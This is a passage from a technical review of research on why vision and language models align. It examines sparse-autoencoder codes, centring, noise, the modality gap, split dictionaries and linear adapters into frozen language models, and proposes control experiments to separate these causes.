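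A likely reason for the drop is that sparse codes contain little information about distant items. Any two items that share no active features have a cosine of exactly 0, so the code can't rank such pairs by similarity. Sparse codes also lose meaningful overlap between directions, such as those for "dog" and "wolf".

### Subtracting the average

A model's representations often share a large component, which can hide the differences between them. For example, if three items are at (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), the first has a cosine of 0.89 with the second and −1 with the third. Adding (10, 0) to each moves them to (11, 0), (11, 0.5) and (9, 0). The first item's cosine is then 0.999 with the second and 1 with the third, so the third becomes its nearest neighbour. The offset hides differences along its own direction. A model with the same items and no offset, or an offset in another direction,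 would give different nearest neighbours.

To test the effect of such offsets, Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average representation over COCO and rescaled the results to length 1, a step called *centring*. This raised the ten-neighbour overlap, averaged over ten random samples of 1,000 items, for every pair of models. The results were similar on two other collections of captioned images, CC3M and Visual Genome, and for nearly all the other scores. Bangachev and colleagues add that the average may be only the largest part of a model's bias.

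The gains from centring were small. The colour scale in the plot of its effect runs from −0.06 to 0.06, compared with −0.24 to 0.24 in the plot of sparse minus dense overlap.

An SAE gets the benefit of centring automatically, because it subtracts a bias that starts out as the average representation. A fair comparison would therefore set sparse codes against centred dense vectors. In the captions of the sparse comparison, Bangachev and colleagues call the dense features "raw", the word they also use for uncentred vectors in the centring experiment. The dense features were therefore probably uncentred, which would have given the sparse codes an advantage unrelated to sparsity.

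Centring can't explain the largest gains. Each colour scale seems to end at the largest difference in its plot, since the limits (0.0611 and 0.2433) aren't round numbers. If so, centring adds at most 0.06 for any pair, and the pair with the largest sparse gain would still gain at least 0.18 over centred vectors. But where the gain is only a few hundredths, centring could account for all of it.

### Discarding noise

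Random errors in representations lower alignment because different models make different errors. If an SAE's active features capture the attributes and its residual is mostly error, the sparse code contains less error than the original representation.

Bangachev and colleagues looked for noise of this kind in text models. A model has fewer training examples of a rare word, so it should represent the word less precisely. The typical error of an average over n independent observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the same holds for words, a word that is four times as rare should have twice the error.

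The experiment had four steps:

1. Take the most common English words, with frequencies from a public library called wordfreq, and sort them from common to rare.
2. Select a window of 500 words and compute the ten-neighbour overlap between a language model and a text embedding model on those words.
3. Move the window 250 words down the list and repeat.
4. Fit a straight line to the overlap as a function of f^(−1/2), where f is the average frequency in the window.

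The overlap fell as the words became rarer, and the line fitted well for most pairs of models. Across the plotted range, word frequency f falls from about one word in 600 to about one in 20,000, and the overlap drops by roughly 0.1 on the steepest lines. The trend was weaker when both models were language models or both were embedding models.

Rare words differ from common ones in other ways, and Bangachev and colleagues checked two of them. Models often split rare words into several tokens, but the trend remained for words that are a single token in every model. It also remained when the researchers tested nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

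Another possible cause is how closely the words in a window are related. Common words include groups with closely related meanings, such as family members and parts of the body. A rare word may have no close match among the other 499 words in its window, so its ten nearest neighbours may all be poor matches. The models' lists of neighbours could then differ even if their representations had no errors. Adding the same set of common words to every window as possible neighbours would reduce this problem.

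The good fit to f^(−1/2) is also weaker evidence for the statistical argument than it looks, because the argument predicts how the error grows but doesn't imply that overlap falls in proportion to it.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that noise lowers alignment between text models, but it involved no images or SAEs, so it can't show that SAEs remove noise. They might remove rare attributes instead, as most types of SAE did in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. One could test this by training SAEs on the same word vectors and comparing the gain in alignment for common and rare words. If SAEs mainly remove noise, rare words should gain more.

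An SAE may also discard real information. Koepke and colleagues found that two image models agree on fine detail that image and text models organise differently. If an SAE drops some of this detail, the overlap between an image model and a text model could rise while the overlap between two image models falls. Bangachev and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which the few pairs of models that lost overlap were mostly within one modality. They instead propose that models of the same modality have similar dictionaries, and that sparse codes lose the agreement this similarity produces.

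The residuals, the parts that the SAEs fail to rebuild, could help decide between these explanations. One could measure the neighbour overlap between the residuals of two image models trained on different data. If the residuals are only noise, the overlap should be at chance level.

### Changing the weights

Before comparing sparse codes, Bangachev and colleagues removed features active on more than 10% of items, because these are unlikely to represent a single concept. They also removed features active on less than 0.001%, which are probably noise.

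Removing common features can change which items are neighbours. Suppose an image model's SAE has features for "outdoors", "bridge", "dog" and "night":

| Photograph | Outdoors | Bridge | Dog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge by day | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in a park | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge by night | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The night photograph is so dark that the "outdoors" feature isn't active. The bridge by day has a cosine of 0.9 with the dog and 0.22 with the bridge at night. Without "outdoors", its cosine is 0 with the dog and 0.71 with the bridge at night. Captions usually mention a bridge or a dog but rarely say that a photograph was taken outdoors, so a language model would probably place the two bridges close together even before any feature is dropped. Dropping the common feature therefore makes the two models' similarities match, although neither model has changed.

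If each item has 128 active features, at most 1,280 of the 16,384 features can be active on more than 10% of items. If each has 32, at most 320 can. These common features can still contribute a lot to the cosines because many pairs of items share them.

Keeping only the k strongest features also changes the weights, because it drops weak similarities between two items that can add up to a large one. This cutoff affects captions more, since a caption's code keeps up to 32 features and an image's keeps up to 128.

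The image model MAE may have gained mainly from such changes. Its dense vectors align unusually poorly with other models, and sparse codes largely remove this disadvantage. In the feature strengths that Bangachev and colleagues report for codes with 64 active features, the 95th percentile for MAE-Huge is only about half that for DINOv2-Base, although both models' dense vectors have length 1. This suggests that more of MAE's representation lies in the parts left out of the comparison, which are the average, the removed features and the residual. If those parts contain little information about what a picture shows, removing them by any method would improve alignment.

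Computing the overlap with and without the filter would show how much the filter matters. It would also help to apply a similar correction to the dense vectors, such as *whitening*, which rescales a model's main directions of variation so that they all vary equally. This stops a few directions from dominating the cosines.

### Artefacts of the procedure

Bangachev and colleagues trained each SAE on the same dataset they used to measure alignment. This is less of a problem than testing a classifier on its training data, because the image SAE was trained without captions and the text SAE without images. Memorising a photograph gives the image SAE no information about which captions resemble each other. But both SAEs may specialise in the kinds of scene common in COCO, so the gain in alignment might not carry over to other images. Training SAEs on CC3M and testing them on COCO would show whether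 it does.

Longon and colleagues trained the SAEs for real models on ImageNet's training images and computed soft matching on its 50,000 validation images. Evaluating on held-out data therefore doesn't rule out a gain from sparsity, at least for soft matching between two image models.

Shared random choices could also create some agreement. If the SAEs for two models use the same random seed, they may train on the same items in the same order, and resampling may create features from the same photographs and captions. Different seeds would prevent this.

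The gain might also be smaller if all model types had the same number of active features, k. Bangachev and colleagues report feature strengths for all models at several values of k, so a comparison at equal k should need little or no new training. They did vary the dictionary size, and halving it to 8,192 features made no qualitative difference.

Finally, sparse codes contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between two codes is never below 0. This distorts scores that depend on the size of the similarities, so Bangachev and colleagues decline to interpret CKA and SVCCA for sparse codes. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem, but ties can still affect it. If an item shares active features with fewer than ten others, the rest of its ten nearest neighbours come from a large group of items whose cosine with it is exactly 0. Software that breaks ties by position in the list would choose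 the same items in both models and raise the overlap. Shuffling the captions would reveal this by giving an overlap above the usual shuffled level of 0.01.

### Controls that would separate the causes

One could measure how much each change contributes by computing the overlap for a series of intermediate vectors:

| Vectors | What differs from the raw dense vectors |
|---|---|
| Centred | No common offset |
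| Centred and whitened | No offset, more equal weights |
| Centred and reduced to the main directions of variation (PCA) | No offset, small variations discarded |
| SAE reconstructions from the filtered codes, without the bias | No offset, residual discarded, common and very rare features removed |
| Sparse codes | All the changes in the row above, and overlapping directions separated |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of unmixing alone. If every direction has length 1, the inner product of two reconstructions is z₁ᵀGz₂, while that of their codes is z₁ᵀz₂, so they differ only in the overlaps between directions. If the reconstructions align as well as the codes, unmixing doesn't raise alignment. If whitened vectors align as well as the codes, the gain doesn't require an SAE.

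In their main experiments, Bangachev and colleagues test both the centred vectors and the sparse codes, but compare each only with dense vectors. Liu and colleagues used reconstructions in their DINO and CLIP test, but as targets for the codes to predict. That test checked their theory in a case where superposition is certain, and it doesn't separate the causes.

An SAE with the same size and top-k step, but with its weights left at their random starting values, would test whether the learned features matter. Items with similar dense vectors would still tend to activate the same random features, so the codes would preserve some of the neighbourhoods. If these random codes raised the overlap between language and vision models as much as trained SAEs do, the gain would come from sparse coding in general. Longon and colleagues included random SAEs as a baseline for soft matching and regression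 to separate the effect of learned features from that of longer and sparser codes.

Another control would pair a trained language model with an untrained image model, since SAEs can find interpretable-looking features even in networks with random weights. The two models may still align slightly, because even a random network gives similar vectors to pictures with similar colours, and pictures of the sea, for example, are mostly blue. If sparse codes increased this alignment by the same factor as they do for trained models, the increase would be weak evidence that the trained models share attributes.

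## Does one concept have one direction in jointly trained models?

CLIP and similar models put images and text in the same space, so researchers can train one SAE on both and check whether a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" activate the same feature. Ordinary SAEs mostly learn features that are much more active for images than for text, or the reverse, even though CLIP's training moved each photograph's vector towards its caption's. Either the SAEs divide up the space badly, or CLIP has two directions for "dog". The second possibility seems to count against the idea that models align because they share attributes.

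### The modality gap

Even in jointly trained models, images and text occupy separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues described this separation, the *modality gap*, in 2022. Papadimitriou and colleagues found it in all four models they studied (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). Two images or two texts tend to have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a text are almost perpendicular on average.

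An invented example with four coordinates shows how this can happen:

| | Photograph | Caption | Dog | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Caption about a dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Photograph of a giraffe | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Caption about a giraffe | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The dog photograph is closer to the giraffe photograph (cosine 0.64) than to its own caption (0.36). CLIP's training doesn't penalise this, because it only compares photographs with captions, and the dog photograph's own caption is still the closest one (the giraffe caption has a cosine of 0).

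An SAE can rebuild these four vectors exactly in two ways. It can use the four coordinates as features, with two active for each item, so that the dog photograph and its caption share the "dog" feature. Or it can have a separate feature for each row, such as "photograph of a dog", with only one active for each item. The second dictionary is sparser, but the dog photograph and its caption share no features, so the cosine between their codes is 0. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls this a *split dictionary*. In this example the dictionary can split even though "dog" has a single direction in the space.

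### Single-modality features and the bridges between them

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 vectors of images and captions from COCO. They gave each feature a *modality score*, its average activation for images divided by the sum of its average activations for images and for text. A score of 1 means the feature is active only for images, and 0 means only for text. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted features by their average activation, nearly all the weight was at the two extremes.

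They also varied the ratio of images to text in the SAE's training data from 5:1 to 1:5. More text produced more text features, but the most active features looked much the same in two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries.

These are the features that recurred reliably across random seeds. Many of them also distinguish images from text well, so part of their stability may come from directions that mainly represent "this is an image". They can't all be directions of that kind, since the examples of highly active features include "red" and "two women".

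Other features are active for only images or only text, although their directions hardly distinguish the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that this happens because the SAE keeps only the strongest features. Suppose a feature has the direction (0, 0.2, 0.98, 0), which is mostly "dog" with a slight lean towards captions. Its inner product is 0.75 with the dog caption and 0.59 with the dog photograph. If a feature needs 0.7 to be among the top k, this one will be active only for the caption. It will look like a text feature, although its direction fits the photograph nearly as well.

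To find such hidden links, they calculate a *bridge score* for each pair of features:

bridge(i, j) = average of (zᵢ for an image × zⱼ for its caption) × ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩

Here z is a feature's activation, d is its direction, and the average is over matching images and captions. In the split dictionary above, suppose 5% of the pairs are about dogs. The features for dog photographs and dog captions then have a bridge score of 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018, while the features for dog photographs and giraffe captions have a score of 0.

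The bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average inner product between a rebuilt image and its rebuilt caption, leaving out the SAE's bias. They therefore break down the closeness of matching images and captions into contributions from feature pairs, even if the dictionary is completely split. However, they don't subtract what mismatched images and captions would give. Two features that are each active for half of all inputs will often be active together by chance, and will score highly if their directions are similar.

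### Training SAEs to share features

If the SAE is to blame for the split, a different training objective should produce shared features. Kaushik and colleagues first prove that a split dictionary can always be replaced by one with shared features, as long as matching pairs have positive inner products:

1. Take an image and its caption. Since their inner product is positive, at least one of the image's features must point partly in the same direction as one of the caption's features.
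2. Write that text feature as a part along the image feature plus a remainder, and add the remainder to the dictionary as a new direction.
3. The caption's code now includes the image feature. It rebuilds the same vector as before, with at most one more active feature.

In the example, the feature for dog captions becomes 0.36 times the feature for dog photographs plus 0.93 times the remainder. The two codes then have a cosine of 0.36, the same as the original vectors. But the proof adds one new direction for every matching pair, so three million captioned pictures could require three million extra features. The proof therefore doesn't show that a shared dictionary of reasonable size exists.

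To look for one, Kaushik and colleagues add a *group-sparse* penalty to the reconstruction error:

penalty = λ · Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Here z is the image's code and w is its caption's code. If each has one active feature of strength 1, the sum is 2 when the features are different and 1.41 when they are the same. A second version also hides a random fifth of CLIP's features at each training step, the same ones for the image and the caption, so both codes must rely on the features that remain.

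They tested whether the codes can classify images without training on labels, by choosing the class whose name has the code most similar to the image's. If the dictionary were completely split, every cosine would be 0 and the choice would be a guess. They did not test the method on artificial data with known features.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
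|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from an ordinary TopK SAE | 66% | 42% | 30% |
| Codes from a group-sparse SAE | 81% | 53% | 35% |
| Codes from a group-sparse SAE with hidden features | 84% | 55% | 37% |
| CLIP's dense vectors | 92% | 69% | 69% |

The penalty clearly helps, though on ImageNet the codes remain far behind the dense vectors. The ordinary SAE also does much better than guessing, so its dictionary is only partly split. In another ordinary SAE that Kaushik and colleagues trained on COCO, 65% of the features were active for at least one image and at least one caption. With the penalty and hidden features, 84% were. Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality scores suggest a much sharper split because they account for how strongly a feature is active. A feature that is active for thousands of captions and one photograph counts as shared in Kaushik and colleagues' percentages, but its modality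 score is close to 0.

The group-sparse SAE also subtracts separate biases from images and text. In the four-row example, subtracting the average photograph from the photographs and the average caption from the captions makes each photograph identical to its caption. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the biases alone. Kaushik and colleagues tested the penalty with and without hidden features but don't report testing separate biases without the penalty.

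Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about how strongly features are active. If images and text share a feature k, its average squared activation should be the same for both:

average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over texts

They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. The loss they use to encourage it is

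loss = reconstruction error − β · (average cosine between the codes of matching images and captions)

with β around 0.0001. This asks for more than equal energy. A feature that responded to dogs in photographs and equally often and strongly to cars in captions would satisfy the assumption, but it wouldn't make the codes of matching pairs more similar.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the penalty on artificial vectors with 20 active features each, whose cosines resembled CLIP's. They measured how accurately the activations of the learned features matched those of the true ones. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, accuracy was 0.29 without the penalty and 0.52 with it. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty, so it didn't appear to create false shared features. The 0.29 result shows that an ordinary SAE can miss shared directions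 that exist, which matters when interpreting split dictionaries.

They then trained SAEs on six models from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families, and measured the ratio of alignment from shared features to alignment from single-modality features. Adding the penalty raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.2 in the smaller CLIP model, and by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9 in the other five. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but its table shows an increase that large only for the smaller CLIP. The explained variance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

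Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by measuring how far images and captions lie from their tenth-nearest image. The two sets of distances were similar after the removal, but they remained clearly different when the researchers instead moved the average image and the average caption to the same point. In five models, removing these features hardly affected how often a search found the right match. In the smaller CLIP, recall changed by 0.125, so the claim that shared features carry the entire alignment signal is too strong for that model.

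The single-modality features included signs of bad cropping in images and patterns of names in text, which one would not expect a photograph and its caption to share.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, change the training without using matching pairs. They worked with middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes pieces of images together with text in a language model, so their results may not carry over to CLIP. They group the patches of each image into regions, based on how much attention the model pays from one patch to another and how close the patches are. If s is the overall strength of feature j in region g, the two penalties are

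(λ₁/N) · Σⱼ (Σ_g s)² + (λ₂/G) · Σ_g Σⱼ s

for N features and G regions. The first discourages a feature from being active in several regions. If one feature has a strength of 1 in two regions, its squared sum is 4, but two features with one region each add up to only 2. The second penalty encourages each region to use few features.

Liao and colleagues evaluated this on Qwen, where nobody knows the true features. Language models described what activates each feature in images and in text, and judged whether the two descriptions agree. The last column below multiplies the first two results:

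| Layer | Features active for both, ordinary → structured | Descriptions agree, among these | Descriptions agree, among all described features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The features that were still active for both modalities were slightly more consistent, but there were fewer of them, and the overall share of features with the same meaning in images and text fell in three of the four layers. The table also shows that about 70% of the features active in both modalities in the ordinary SAEs had different meanings in each, so being active in both is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning. One feature of a structured SAE responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. These mismatches are also a reason for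 caution about Kaushik and colleagues' counts.

### Two directions for one concept

Lee and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the split reflects the models themselves. They trained one SAE on image vectors from COCO and another on text vectors. They looked for image and text features that were active for the same image-text pairs, and calculated the cosine between their directions. Two features for baseball had activations with a correlation of 0.67 and directions with a cosine of 0.58, and two for policemen had a cosine of 0.50. Even when the correlation was above 0.8, the cosines were typically well below 1. This held for two sizes each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2.

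The image and text directions differ, but their cosines of 0.5 to 0.6 are far above the 0.035 or so that is typical of two random directions in a 512-dimensional space. Changing the seed also changes the directions. Between Papadimitriou and colleagues' runs, the average cosine was 0.92 for the most active features and 0.16 for all features. For common concepts, cosines of 0.5 to 0.6 therefore suggest a real difference between images and text, but for rare concepts the seeds alone might explain the difference. Training two SAEs on the images with different seeds, and matching their features in the same way, would show how much difference to expect from the seed alone.

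Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but they assume that an image and its caption have exactly the same attributes at the same strengths. They write the image as Σ zᵢφᵢ and the caption as Σ zᵢψᵢ, where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the directions of concept i in images and text. If φᵢ and ψᵢ were the same for every concept, the two vectors would be identical and there would be no gap. Without that assumption, a gap alone is not evidence of different directions. In the four-row example, "dog" has only one direction, but there is still a gap because the photograph and the caption each have an attribute that the other lacks.

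Their analysis of the training penalties is more informative. Suppose that a concept's two directions have a cosine of ρ. If one feature has to represent both, the best it can do is to point halfway between them, which loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared strength in each modality. For ρ = 0.5 that is 25%. An SAE with enough features rebuilds the vectors better by keeping two, unless a penalty outweighs the loss. For the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues, in a simplified case with a single concept, its weight would have to exceed

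2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

which is 0.67 for ρ = 0.5. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold, and a second one above which the SAE switches the concept off altogether.

Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001. The scales of the two losses may not be exactly comparable, but the difference is so large that their penalty probably can't merge clearly different directions. It may mostly favor some dictionaries over others that rebuild the vectors about equally well, which would make it a weaker intervention than Lee and colleagues suggest.

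Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and pairing their features after training. They calculate the correlation between every image feature and every text feature over matching image-text pairs, then choose the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation.

They tested this on artificial vectors with 1,024 shared concepts, 512 that occurred only in images and 512 only in text. When a concept's two directions were close but not identical, a single SAE tended to merge them and made larger errors than two separate SAEs. When the cosine between the two directions was 0.5, pairing the features afterwards recovered the directions better than either penalty and made the codes of matching pairs more similar.

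When the directions were identical, the single SAE did better than the separate ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who found that an ordinary SAE did badly in that case on their artificial data. The two tests used different types of SAE and different ways of generating the vectors, so it isn't clear which is the better guide to CLIP.

On real CLIP vectors, Lee and colleagues measured how often the right caption or image came first in a search, and how well the codes classified ImageNet photographs:

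| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with the equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, features paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Before the pairing, the two SAEs scored about 0% on all three tasks because their features were numbered arbitrarily. The rise to 16% is good evidence that many image features have a counterpart among the text features, even though the SAEs were trained separately. Pairing by correlation would also work if the counterparts had identical directions, so the rise isn't evidence that their directions differ.

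### Two ways to write the same vectors

The two diagnoses are less opposed than they seem. Suppose that the image and text directions for "baseball" have a cosine of 0.58. We can write them as

φ = 0.76·s + 0.65·u
ψ = 0.76·s + 0.65·v

where s, u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. Lee and colleagues would describe φ and ψ as two directions for one concept. Dhimoïla and colleagues would describe s as a shared feature, and u and v as single-modality features. Both descriptions rebuild exactly the same vectors.

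Which description is simpler depends on whether other concepts have the same u and v. If u is the same for baseball, dogs and giraffes, a single extra image feature is enough for all of them, and it makes sense to say each concept has one direction. If every concept has its own u, it is simpler to say each has two. One could test this by subtracting the text direction from the image direction for many matched pairs of features and checking whether the differences lie along a few common directions.

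The evidence suggests that some differences between images and text are shared across concepts, while others are specific to particular concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a few very active single-modality features account for much of the gap, which points to shared differences. But Lee and colleagues' SAEs had separate biases for images and text, which can absorb a constant difference, and the directions still didn't match.

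### Shared neighbours without shared directions

For the explanation of alignment, the dispute matters less than one might expect. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares images with images and captions with captions. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, for two items with codes z and z′, these similarities are

between the images: Σᵢⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩
between the captions: Σᵢⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ⟨ψᵢ, ψⱼ⟩

Neither the similarities among images nor those among captions include the inner product between an image direction and a text direction. Suppose that the image directions for "dog" and "giraffe" are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the text directions are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every image is then perpendicular to every caption, so CLIP could not match them. The similarities among the images are still identical to those among the captions, and each image has the same nearest neighbours as its caption.

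Finding different directions for the same concept in images and text therefore refutes the claim that a concept has one direction for both modalities. Bangachev and colleagues don't need a claim that strong, because they give each model its own dictionary.

It would be a real problem for the explanation if no text feature were active for the captions of the photographs that activate a given image feature. Lee and colleagues' pairing method can test this, and it would also work for Llama and DINOv2 because it relies only on activations. The matching features they found in CLIP are encouraging but not surprising, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures.

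The penalties of Kaushik and colleagues and of Dhimoïla and colleagues can't provide this kind of evidence. They use matching pairs to make the codes agree, so some of the agreement comes from training the SAE. They are reasonable for editing or searching CLIP's vectors, but they can't help explain why models trained without pairs agree. Training the same SAE with shuffled captions would show how much agreement a penalty can create by itself. The group-sparse penalty, for example, would still reward features that are active for both an image and an unrelated caption.

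Pairing features after training also requires images with matching captions, but it only renumbers the features and can't change what activates them. With thousands of features to choose from, some pairs will match by chance, so the test has to use different images and captions from those used for pairing. Bangachev and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't pair features.

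## Can visual features be mapped linearly into a language model?

A stricter test than comparing neighbours is to multiply an image model's vectors by a matrix, feed the results to a *frozen* language model (one whose weights stay fixed), and see whether it can describe the picture. This is stricter because one model has to use the other's vectors. If both models encode the same attributes as directions, one matrix can turn the image model's directions into the language model's. A matrix acts on a sum term by term, so the same matrix works for every object represented as a sum of those directions.

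Such a matrix can be written down. Let pᵢ be a linear probe that reads attribute i from an image vector, and tᵢ the language model's direction for that attribute. Then

W = t₁p₁ᵀ + t₂p₂ᵀ + …

reads each attribute from the image and writes it where the language model expects it. In the earlier example of two models with the same attributes, the cosine between a chapel and a tunnel was 0 in one model and 0.8 in the other. The matrix whose rows are the second model's probes, (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), converts its vectors into the first model's exactly.

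The mapping works even though the chapel and the tunnel are more similar in one model than in the other. The test is therefore more lenient than a neighbour score, because the angles don't have to match, but it is also stricter, because every attribute has to reach the language model in a usable form.

### The first linear adapters

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, through a single linear layer. GPT-J receives the layer's outputs where it would normally receive word vectors. The researchers trained only the linear layer, using image captioning as the task. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. They expected CLIP to be easier to connect than an encoder trained only on images, because CLIP had already learned from captions.

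This training rewards any input that leads to the right caption, so the mapped vectors, called *visual tokens*, don't have to resemble the vectors of words such as "bridge". *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether they do.

### Visual tokens layer by layer

Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They froze both models and trained a linear adapter, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Each image became 256 visual tokens. The system worked reasonably well, with 73% accuracy on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

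Because Gemma's weights hadn't changed, SAEs that other researchers had trained on its text representations could serve as a measuring device. Venhoff and colleagues used them to measure three things at each layer:

- *Reconstruction error.* This is the average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖² over the visual tokens v. It is low if text features are enough to rebuild the visual tokens.
- *Share of active features.* A text token activates only a small share of the dictionary. If a visual token activates far more, the SAE probably has no concise description for it.
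- *Matching descriptions.* They took the three features that the visual tokens activated most strongly, after removing very common ones. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the image.

For comparison, they gave Gemma the same information as text. In the early layers, visual tokens had a high error and a high share of active features, and descriptions rarely matched. All three measures converged around layer 18.

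Venhoff and colleagues infer that CLIP's output fits Gemma's middle and later layers more naturally than its early ones. However, the adapter feeds the visual tokens in at the start, so they have passed through many of Gemma's non-linear layers by layer 18. Those layers may have created the match found there. One could test this by training an adapter that feeds its output directly into layer 18.

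*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* provides some independent support for their reading. It compares separately trained image models with language models that read only captions and so never process visual tokens. For each pair of layers, the researchers fitted a linear regression from one model's vectors to the other's and tested it on held-out items. Predictions were poor for the earliest layers of both models and improved through the middle and later ones, so later language layers do seem to have more in common with image models. However, even early language layers could predict late vision layers fairly well.

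The reconstruction error isn't divided by the length of the vectors, so visual tokens three times as long as text tokens would have nine times the error at the same relative accuracy. This could exaggerate the early mismatch. The matching criterion is also lenient, since only one of three descriptions has to match. Judging the same descriptions against a different image would show how often they match by chance.

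Olson and colleagues looked for features shared between text and images in LLaVA 1.5. They trained an SAE on a middle layer and recorded the strongest 1% of features when LLaVA answered a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image, and again when it described a picture of a clock. The two sets overlapped for nearly all the ImageNet classes they examined.

This is weak evidence about visual tokens, because Olson and colleagues took the "image" features from LLaVA's written response. If the response mentions a clock, features for the word "clock" will be active regardless of the visual tokens. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary. A useful control would compare the picture of a clock with the definition of something else, since some features may be active in any description.

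### Training visual tokens to fit text features

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) make the match part of the training. Their method, VISTA, again trains only a linear adapter between two frozen models, but adds a term to the loss:

loss = captioning error + average over layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²

The second term applies to the first five layers of the language model and penalises visual tokens that the model's text SAEs can't reconstruct. The text features already have labels, so those labels also describe parts of images. Kravets and colleagues tested CLIP as well as DINOv2 and I-JEPA, both trained only on images.

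They first repeated the analysis by Venhoff and colleagues without the extra term. In Gemma, the visual tokens again came to fit the text features in later layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they didn't fit at any layer, yet LLaMA with DINOv2 answered 77% of POPE's questions correctly, the same as Gemma-2-2B. So a language model can use visual tokens that its text SAEs describe badly, and a working adapter isn't evidence that it maps image features onto text features.

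With the extra term, visual tokens matched the text features from the first layer on. For DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the average share of images with a matching description across layers roughly tripled to 63%. It was still 58% for sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs. These images activated about 69 of some 16,000 features per visual token, compared with 79 for text.

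This partly answers the objection that the language model itself produces the match, because its first layers have done little processing. It shows that a linear map can turn DINOv2's vectors almost directly into sparse sums of text features that fit the picture.

The extra term had mixed effects on the system's usefulness. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, changed as follows:

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
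|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.0% → 41.0% | 43.5% → 42.1% | 40.5% → 39.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.6% → 44.2% | 47.4% → 47.3% | 44.9% → 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3% → 44.5% | 41.0% → 51.6% | 39.6% → 44.5% |

The largest gains were in LLaMA, where the visual tokens had not come to fit the text features by themselves.

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the text features have the expected effect on visual tokens. They selected the image patches that show an object, then subtracted the direction of its text feature or added the direction of another. In one example, adding "dog" to the patches of a cat on a couch made Gemma describe a dog on a couch. In a test on 100 images, a language model gave each new description 2 points if the object had changed and nothing was invented, 1 if other details were invented, and 0 if the edit failed. The averages for Gemma-2-2B, with two earlier methods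 that edit CLIP's own features for comparison, were:

| Method | Image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on CLIP's whole-image vector | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on CLIP's patches (PatchSAE) | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Linear adapter without the SAE term | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Linear adapter without the SAE term | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

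For DINOv2, the same edits hardly worked without the SAE term and usually worked with it. This is convincing evidence that the training moved the visual tokens to where text directions have their usual meaning.

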